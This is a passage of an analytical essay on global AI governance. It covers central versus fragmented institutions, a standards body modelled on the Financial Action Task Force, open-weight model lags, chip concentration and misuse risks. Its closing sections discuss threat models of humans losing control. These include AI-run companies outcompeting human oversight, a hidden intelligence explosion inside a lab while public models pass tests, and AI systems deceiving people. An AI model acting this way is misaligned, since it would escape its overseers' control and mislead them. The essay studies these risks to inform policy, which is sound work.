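In 2020 Cihon and colleagues drew six criteria from the history of trade, environmental and arms agreements. They found that political power and efficiency favour a central body, while slowness and the difficulty of combining wide membership with strict rules count against one. The other two criteria, forum shopping and policy coordination, can count for or against it.

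A central body with political power can spread common principles across a whole field. Under the World Trade Organization (WTO), countries came to accept that they should treat all members equally. The UN's Internet Governance Forum, by contrast, discusses many subjects but can't negotiate agreements. Cihon and colleagues suspect, however, that the WTO and the International Monetary Fund owe much of their strength to American backing. The events of 2026 support this view. The UN's AI bodies are weak because the strongest states gave them no powers, and merging them with WAICO wouldn't give them any.

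The case for efficiency has held up better. In 2026 a diplomat following AI might have attended meetings in Geneva and Shanghai in July and in New York in September, with another summit due in Geneva in June 2027. A ministry with two AI specialists can't prepare properly for all of them. Attending doesn't guarantee influence either. A former G20 negotiator points out in Prothom Alo's *এআই ‘শাসনব্যবস্থায়’ ভূরাজনীতির টানাপোড়েন* that countries must endorse the OECD's AI principles before they can join its 46-member AI partnership. The OECD is a club of mostly rich countries, and many others had no chance to help write those principles.

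Large negotiations are slow. In 1947, 19 countries needed 8 months to agree on a 26% cut in tariffs. The talks that began in 1986 involved 125 parties and took 91 months to reach a 38% cut. The smaller group agreed on almost eight times as large a cut per month of talks, although the later talks also covered many other subjects. China went from proposing WAICO to ratifying the agreement in only about 16 months, but it asked members to promise very little.

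Central bodies can also be brittle. If companies capture one, or it stops being useful, it can still block a better replacement. Cihon and colleagues therefore consider a badly designed central body worse than fragmentation.

The choice between broad membership and deep commitments now looks like the greatest obstacle to a central body. In 2015 negotiators weakened the Paris Agreement on climate change so that the American president could join without the Senate's approval, and the United States later left anyway. Similarly, every country can attend the UN dialogue on AI, which binds nobody, and WAICO admits members whatever their political system or values. The leaders who wanted binding measures came from just over 20 countries. According to Trager, the United States and China own more than four fifths of the world's computing power for AI, so strict limits accepted by every other country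 would cover less than a fifth of it.

Cihon and colleagues suggest that powerful countries may accept some narrow treaties even if they reject a comprehensive one. Experience with autonomous weapons has been discouraging, though. Governments have discussed them in Geneva since 2014, and efforts to negotiate a binding treaty recently suffered a setback, according to Goldberg's *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN*.

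Forum shopping means taking an issue to whichever institution is likely to decide it the way one wants. Rich countries once moved the issue of intellectual property from a UN development body to a specialised agency and then to the World Trade Organization, over the protests of poorer countries. The United States has led most successful moves of this kind. China has now built its own forum, and the United States prefers small groups of allies.

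Weaker countries can also seek better terms from rival regimes. Brazil joined WAICO while considering a law modelled on the European Union's, which The Rio Times interprets as a hedge. This gives Brazil some bargaining power, as long as nobody makes it choose a side. Prothom Alo cites a Reuters report that the American State Department was preparing to press partners in its AI initiatives to choose.

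Separate institutions sometimes learn to work together, and many trade agreements merged into one organisation, although that took decades. Renata Dwan of the UN Foundation, whom Goldberg interviewed, sees growing agreement at the UN that AI safety needs attention. During negotiations on the UN's 2024 Global Digital Compact, some developing countries had suspected that "safety" was a way to deny them the technology. WAICO also treats the UN as its central forum, according to Klerk.ru's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ*.

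There are also signs of conflict. A company that passes a safety audit for one bloc might have to repeat it for the other. Cihon and colleagues would judge whether fragmentation is working by monitoring whether institutions contradict one another, support one another and fill gaps. The evidence on the first two is mixed, and the record on filling gaps is poor because no international institution has authority over the training of frontier models.

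### A regime complex or a network

In 2023 OpenAI's founders proposed an equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency for superintelligence, and Guterres supported the idea. Less than a year later many experts had stopped looking for a single institution. The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by Emma Klein and Stewart Patrick, predicted a regime complex, in which different bodies would build scientific understanding, set standards, share AI's benefits and protect collective security. Some would include every country and others only a few. They could begin with declarations and norms, since treaties on many issues would be impossible for years.

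The forecast has been fairly accurate so far. The UN panel works on scientific understanding, and WAICO has taken up some of the work on standards and benefits. Klein and Patrick also warned that a regime complex could leave gaps and dissatisfied countries could create rival institutions. The largest gap is in collective security, the main reason people give for wanting a world authority.

In *Network architecture for global AI policy* (Brookings Institution, 2025), Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues regard dispersed governance as an advantage. They compare it to the internet, which has no central governing body and can route data around a failure. If one forum gets stuck, another can carry on, and governments can learn from several experiments at once. They also argue that AI is changing too fast for anyone to know yet what a central body should do.

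This reasoning works well for detecting dangers. If five institutions each have an independent 50% chance of noticing that a model is dangerous, the chance that at least one does is about 97%. But if none of them can stop its release, adding a sixth with no power to stop it won't help prevent it. Internet traffic needs only one open route, whereas a limit on dangerous training has to hold everywhere someone could do it.

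Kerry and colleagues also cite Metcalfe's law, which holds that a network's value grows with the square of the number of connected points. Ten institutions can form 45 pairs, and twenty can form 190. Each pair can share information but can also produce conflicting rules, so coordination work grows just as fast.

Their best precedent is ICANN, the non-profit organisation that manages internet domain names. It was originally tied to the American government and now answers to a loose community of users, companies and governments. It has lasted, which is encouraging, but dispersed governance of the network did little to stop a few companies from dominating internet search, social media and cloud computing during the same decades.

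### Whether fragmentation spreads power

A country can belong to any of five AI forums and still have no influence over any frontier developer. Washington ordered the June shutdown, the subject of Rasser's *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (2026), without needing a global regulator. If China also restricts its best models to approved users, two governments will decide which frontier systems everyone else may use.

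Private investment is similarly lopsided, and another advisory body would not change that or the American lead in notable models. In 2025, private investment came to $286 billion in the United States and $12 billion in China, and American developers produced 59 notable models to China's 35, according to Stanford University figures quoted by Prothom Alo.

Fragmentation prevents any institution from becoming a world ruler and lets countries such as Brazil bargain with more than one side. But it leaves most power where it is now, with the American and Chinese governments and a few companies. A central body wouldn't necessarily do better. The two governments would demand special rights before joining, and without them the body would have little frontier AI to govern. Other countries would gain more by pooling their control over large markets and essential parts of the chip supply chain.

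### Spreading rules through trade

Trager's proposal would use both. He wants an international body that sets AI safety standards, as similar bodies do for aviation, shipping and finance. Those bodies judge whether each government regulates its own companies properly, rather than inspecting the companies themselves. Other governments and markets then put pressure on any government that doesn't.

The Financial Action Task Force, which fights money laundering and terrorist financing, is Trager's main model. The G7, a group of rich democracies, created it in 1989 with a short paragraph in a summit declaration. It examines countries' laws and regulators and puts countries that fall short on a grey list or a blacklist. Members must apply extra scrutiny to transactions with blacklisted countries. A bank that mishandles a risky customer can face fines of billions of dollars and lose the partners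 it needs to handle dollar payments. Many banks therefore stop doing business in listed countries. The task force has grown from 16 members to 40, and about 200 jurisdictions have committed to its standards.

An AI body could start the same way, within months. Its standards might ban models that pose serious biological risks and require outside safety tests. They might allow AI to develop its own successors only under strict supervision and only if people could stop the process. Governments would write these standards into national law, where anyone could check them. Members would trade AI technology only with countries that met the standards. A country that didn't could lose access to chip-printing machines from the Netherlands, optical equipment from Germany, memory chips from South Korea, and chipmaking materials from Japan and Taiwan.

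The body would learn what companies were doing from the firms that rent them computing power. These firms would report suspicious activity, as banks do, and members could eventually build a global register of computing power. If every member imposed the same duty, no provider would need to fear losing customers to a less strict rival. But some frontier developers own their data centres, so they would be reporting on themselves.

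Market access could spread the standards beyond the members. Suppose a developer earns $15 billion a year in member countries, a third of it profit, and the required tests cost $1 billion. Refusing would save $1 billion but lose $5 billion in profit, so the developer will probably agree. Once it has tested a model and fixed the faults, customers in other countries benefit too, unless it spends money on a less safe version for them. In *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety*, LaForge and Orr (2026) propose that India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the EU use their combined market to require tests before release and independent audits. More than 30 political leaders have endorsed a call for closer coordination and an international AI agency.

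Market access gives these countries less influence over models that a company never sells. An intelligence explosion could happen inside a laboratory while its public products passed every test. To prevent that, members would have to threaten to cut companies off from the chip supply chain, which is much more dangerous. The Dutch and South Korean governments depend on the United States for their defence and would hesitate to cut off American companies. Threats to close a market seem more credible, because governments already exclude products that break their rules.

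Trager thinks the body would be worth creating even without the United States and China, though it would be strongest with both. To attract them, he would give them permanent seats in a core group that decides by consensus, but they would still have to follow the rules. These terms are hard to combine because either country could veto a new standard, and could also veto its own blacklisting unless the country under review had to give up its vote.

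This design would answer the American objection about sovereignty fairly well, since legislatures would still make the laws. It would only partly address the worry about competitive advantage, by making it easier for companies from compliant countries to sell abroad. It would also offer some protection against tyranny, since the body would have no force of its own and its members could leave or dissolve it. But countries outside the core group would have reason to worry. In finance, roughly 160 jurisdictions follow standards set by a task force on which they have no seat of their own, because the alternative is isolation from the world's banks. A small country that lost access to advanced AI because of a decision in which it had no vote might see little difference between a standards body and a regulator.

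Trager accepts that such a body couldn't verify compliance as thoroughly as nuclear inspectors do, or stop secret government projects without chip tracking and on-site inspections. He hopes that the body and the register would prepare the way for a treaty organisation with stricter measures. Countries outside the core group would be wise to ask for voting rights before that organisation is created, while the larger powers still need their markets and signatures.

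## Open-weight models and widely spread AI

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download and run. The Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of its model Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, 2026. Even a country with no vote in any AI organisation can download them, and nobody can recall the copies. Some people think such models protect against concentrated power better than any voting rule could. They would spread capable AI so widely that nobody could dominate everyone else, rather than build an authority and then try to restrain it.

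### The case for many hands

*Multipolar AI is Underrated*, an essay from the non-profit Foresight Institute, which funds work on decentralised AI, argues that people have paid too little attention to the dangers of a single AI power. It accepts that a world with many AI powers might be unstable and could allow dangerous biotechnology to spread, but it doubts that one organisation in control would be safer.

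Large institutions tend to expand their remit until they stifle new ideas. The essay's example is the review boards that approve research on human subjects. But many universities and hospitals run their own boards under a shared set of rules, so the example instead suggests that shared rules can stifle new ideas even when many institutions apply them. Fifty AI regulators could cause the same stagnation if they all copied one cautious rulebook.

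A body with ultimate power also attracts people who want that power, and ruthless people have an advantage in the struggle to lead it. Suppose they have a 20% chance of capturing any given organisation. If there is only one, they have a 20% chance of controlling everything. If there are five independent ones, they have about a 0.03% chance of capturing all five, but a 67% chance of capturing at least one. Spreading power makes total tyranny much less likely but increases the chance that someone dangerous has some of it. Whether that is better overall depends on how much harm one bad actor can do while the other four try to stop it.

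The essay also warns that one accident, theft or act of blackmail could ruin a central project. It recommends a computer security principle used in the operating system kernel seL4, where each component can reach only the memory it needs, so a hacker who breaks into one component can't take over the others. Many independent testers are also more likely than one developer's staff to notice that an AI is deceiving people.

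### Buterin's defensive technologies

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, wants to limit the harm one bad actor can do. In *My Techno-Optimism* (2023), he proposed speeding up technologies that help defenders more than attackers and don't need a central operator. He calls this d/acc, where the "d" can stand for "defensive" or "decentralised", among other words. Examples include better air filtering against pandemics and provably secure software against hackers. Unlike Bostrom's Panopticon, an air filter doesn't require officials to decide in advance which people are dangerous, because it works no matter who released the virus.

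Defences like these take time to build. Refitting the world's buildings could take decades, while AI may become dangerous within a few years. In *d/acc: One Year Later* (2025), Buterin considered an emergency measure that could cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two. Large AI chips would stop working unless they received new signatures every week from several international bodies. The same signatures would work for every chip, so the bodies could not stop some chips without stopping all of them.

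Even a leading advocate of decentralisation would consider a global switch. His design removes the power to favour one country's chips over another's, which is much of what critics fear about such switches. But the bodies controlling the switch could still threaten to stop everyone's chips.

### How far behind open models are

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag by counting the days since a publicly available closed model (one whose developer keeps the weights) first matched an open model's score on a broad index of capability. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out and 93 days behind on December 3, because the lag grows until someone publishes a better open model. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Raschka notes that companies may have reached these scores earlier with private models, in which case the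 public is further behind than the figures suggest.

Most other measurements show longer lags. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months for the first part of 2026. In cybersecurity, the best open model in October, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, was six to seven months behind, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The British government's AI Security Institute puts the cyber lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*.

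The measured lag also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, which compares results on 17 benchmarks, finds that open models lag by four to six months when the questions are public but eight to ten when they are private. One likely reason is that some developers have trained their models on the public questions, deliberately or not. A reasonable overall estimate is three to ten months, though the shortest figures probably understate the lag.

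The best open models are Chinese, so the lag between open and closed models overlaps with the gap between China and the United States. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models have trailed American ones by about seven months on average, with a range of four to fourteen months.

Many people who can download a model can't run it. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that the weights of Kimi K3, an earlier version, are about 1.56 terabytes, and that one recommended setup uses at least 64 AI chips. The best open model that fits on a single chip scored 23 points below the top of the same chart. Ordinary users do get older abilities eventually. In August 2025, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that models small enough for consumer hardware were a year or less behind the frontier.

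Users also can't rebuild these models. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) counts 16 notable open releases, none of which includes the full recipe for its training data. People can adapt a downloaded model and keep it for ever, but they depend on its developer for a much better one.

### Why models spread faster than chips

Computing power is much more concentrated than models are. Segal's *The AI Balance of Power* (Council on Foreign Relations) reports that in May 2025 the United States had about 75% of the world's GPU cluster performance (the combined power of large groups of AI chips) and China had 15%. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026), which counts where chips have ended up, reports that 72% of the computing power added worldwide since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China. That leaves about 18% for all other countries, which have nearly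 four fifths of the world's people.

The two sets of figures use different methods, so they don't show that China's share has fallen. But the American share of new computing power rose to 78% in the first half of 2026, according to Yam News' *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成* (2026), a Taiwanese report on Epoch AI's research. China has about 18% of the world's AI chips, though they are weaker on average.

AI companies also differ widely in how much they spend on computing power. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times as much in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu (Z.ai) combined, and OpenAI spent even more.

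A country with few chips can still produce good models by copying existing ones through distillation. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* compares the benefit to having four times as many chips. A country can also put most of its chips into one project. For this reason, RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argues that export controls affect a country's whole AI industry more than they affect any single training run.

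Suppose the leading country has 100 units of computing power and uses 5 of them to train its best model. A follower with a sixteenth as much, or 6.25 units, can also spend 5 on training, and its model may turn out equally good. But even if the models are equal, the leader has 95 units left for experiments, customers and AI agents, which is 76 times the follower's 1.25.

This difference in computing power matters more once AI works by itself. If one unit of computing power can run a million agents, the leader can run 95 million and the follower 1.25 million. Copying a model doesn't close that gap, because each copy needs chips to run. A citizen with a downloaded model can check a minister's claims or find flaws in a voting machine, but can't match a government with millions of agents doing surveillance.

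For work that last year's model can already do, such as routine programming or monitoring cameras, computing power probably matters more than a few months' lead in models. The lead matters more for work that only the newest model can do, such as finding a flaw that all the others missed. In an intelligence explosion the two would reinforce each other, since the country with more chips could run more AI researchers and its lead in models would grow.

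Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* suggests that China might put weaker AI into factories, drones and robots while better American models are still answering questions in data centres. The number of chips a country has indicates how much AI it can run, but a country that runs less could still gain more power by using it well.

The concentration of chips also makes the supply of open models less secure. On November 16, 2026, the US government issued a rule requiring a licence to supply chips to foreign data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that such rentals provide about a fifth of China's AI computing power, and a third of what it can use to train the most advanced models. Lin writes in *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese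 SI Models* that if Moonshot lost all access to overseas chips, its major releases might come more than a year apart instead of every six months. ChinaTalk doubts that the government will enforce the rule fully. Still, people who use Chinese open models to escape American control depend partly on American export policy.

### How many producers the market can support

Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra, in *Concentrating Intelligence* (2024), find that AI developers compete fiercely but that the economics of the industry favour a few large ones. Training costs a great deal before a company sells anything, while serving one more customer costs little. If training costs F, running the model costs m per unit and the company sells q units, its average cost is

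F/q + m

which falls as q rises. A company with more customers can therefore charge less and still make a profit. The shortage of advanced chips favours companies that can pay for them years ahead, and AI-assisted research could widen their lead.

Open release instead pushes prices down, because any cloud company can sell access to a published model. Hindustan Times' *America’s AI labs are under threat from cheap Chinese rivals* gives the example of DeepSeek, which charged $0.28 per million tokens for one of its models while another company sold the same model for $0.18. If $0.18 just covers running costs, DeepSeek has $0.10 per million tokens left to pay for training. To recover $100 million, it would have to sell a quadrillion tokens while competing with a seller that charges over a third less.

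This is excellent for users but makes the next model hard to pay for. Some developers have other reasons to publish. Alibaba and Amazon sell cloud computing, for instance, so a free model can bring them customers. But these reasons may not last if training costs keep rising, and China is already moving towards keeping its most capable models closed.

Open models look much more widespread when measured by use than by revenue. Atlantic Council's *AI innovation* reports that Chinese open models grew from 1.2% to 30% of global AI use during 2025, but the data come from OpenRouter, a marketplace used mainly by developers, and leave out people who use ChatGPT directly. Tom's Hardware notes that closed providers took 96% of the revenue on the same marketplace from May to September 2025, so most of the money that could pay for future training was going to companies that do not release their weights.

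The likely result is a few producers at the frontier and very many users a few months behind. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI research, counts about four substantial providers of closed models and finds that even users of open models mostly use a few of them. Open weights protect users from losing access, as foreigners did in June 2026. They protect users much less against a producer that pulls far ahead and stops publishing.

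### What attackers gain

Wide access also gives AI to people who want to do harm. Bogaart and colleagues report that, in a controlled test, GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six recent versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. It used security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but hadn't yet delivered to users. The attacks could have stolen files from anyone who visited the attacker's web page. The same method failed against Chrome, though a stronger model might succeed.

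Buterin's approach offers a good defense against this kind of attack. Developers can deliver fixes faster and use AI to find flaws before attackers do. The lag lets defenders use a closed model for several months before criminals can download an open model that matches it, but defenders have less time as the lag shrinks.

Biology is harder to defend because billions of people can't be immunized overnight. If a downloadable model could guide an amateur through making a pandemic virus, a few months' warning would not be enough to develop a vaccine and give it to everyone. Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is about this sort of technology. In such cases, the 67% chance of at least one bad actor matters far more than the 0.03% chance that bad actors control everything.

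The provider of a closed model can block a dangerous user or withdraw the model. Once a model's weights are public, users can remove its safeguards and share copies. The AI Security Institute calls this "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", The Decoder reports. People who oppose a world authority because nobody could undo it should have a similar worry about releasing a model that can help someone cause a pandemic.

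Developers could test models for a short list of such abilities and publish weights only for models that lack them. That would preserve most of the benefits of open release. But one developer that ignored the list could defeat the policy, and a national ban wouldn't stop foreign companies from publishing. So even a world with widely spread AI might need a common rule about which models to keep closed, and someone to enforce it.

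### Losing control without a seizure of power

Even if defences hold and no country or company pulls ahead, people might still lose control to a crowd of competing organisations run by AI. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, described how this could happen in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021). In his story, companies automate their management and trade with one another faster than any person can follow. Their owners get richer at first, and no single machine rebels. But the companies keep expanding production until they use up resources that people need and machines don't, such as farmland and clean water.

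*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues more generally that economies, governments and cultures have served people reasonably well partly because they couldn't work without human participation. AI could remove that dependence through small steps that each seem sensible to the people taking them.

The process would begin with competition between companies. Suppose one company lets AI make its decisions and grows by 10% a year, while an equally large rival waits for people to approve decisions and grows by 5%. After 30 years the first company is four times as large as the second. The cautious company's investors will want it to change, even though nobody has forced it to.

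As AI replaces workers, a larger share of income goes to whoever owns the machines. Companies then have less reason to make what ordinary people want, because those people have less to spend. Governments come to depend on taxes from AI companies instead of taxes on wages, and they no longer need many human soldiers or officials. Elections may continue, but a government that ignores its citizens has less to fear from them. Some oil-funded states already show how this can work.

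Culture could change in a similar way. If AI systems write most of the news and entertainment and many people's closest companion is an AI, ideas will spread partly because they suit those systems or the companies that run them. The changes would also reinforce one another. Voters might want to tax automated companies, for example, but the companies would pay for most of the government's budget and produce most of what voters read about the tax. People might eventually be unable to change anything important, even if they kept their legal rights.

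The alignment researcher Paul Christiano questioned Critch's story, arguing that AI systems that really tried to help their owners would warn them and help them find a way out. This is a strong reply to the version in which people starve while their own AI systems do nothing. It is less convincing about the earlier steps, because a loyal AI might correctly tell each owner that slowing down alone would mean losing to a rival, so the race could continue even if everyone had honest advice.

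*Multipolar AI is Underrated* suggests that AI could solve this problem too. Agents that can read one another's code might make agreements that people can't, since each could check in advance that the others would keep their promises. For example, a company's agent could agree to slow down on the condition that all its rivals' agents did too. That would be valuable, but it would only work if the agents' behaviour were predictable from their code, and researchers can't yet predict a modern AI model's behaviour from its weights.

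Ownership could also protect people. If everyone held shares in AI companies, they could live on dividends when wages fell, and companies would still want them as customers. But shares depend on legal protection, which a government that no longer needed its citizens could remove. Wide ownership would therefore work best if people established it while governments still depended on them.

Societies have limited competition before. In 1847 the British Parliament restricted women and young people in textile mills to ten hours' work a day, despite warnings that foreign competitors would gain. Kulveit and colleagues' argument is weakest where it assumes that people would let their influence decline for decades without a similar response. But the campaigners of 1847 had leverage because the mills couldn't run without workers. People who want to require human approval for important decisions, or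 to tax automation, would be wise to do so before they lose that kind of leverage. They would also need other large economies to adopt similar rules, because a country that held its companies to 5% growth while its neighbours' grew at 10% would face the same pressure as the cautious company.
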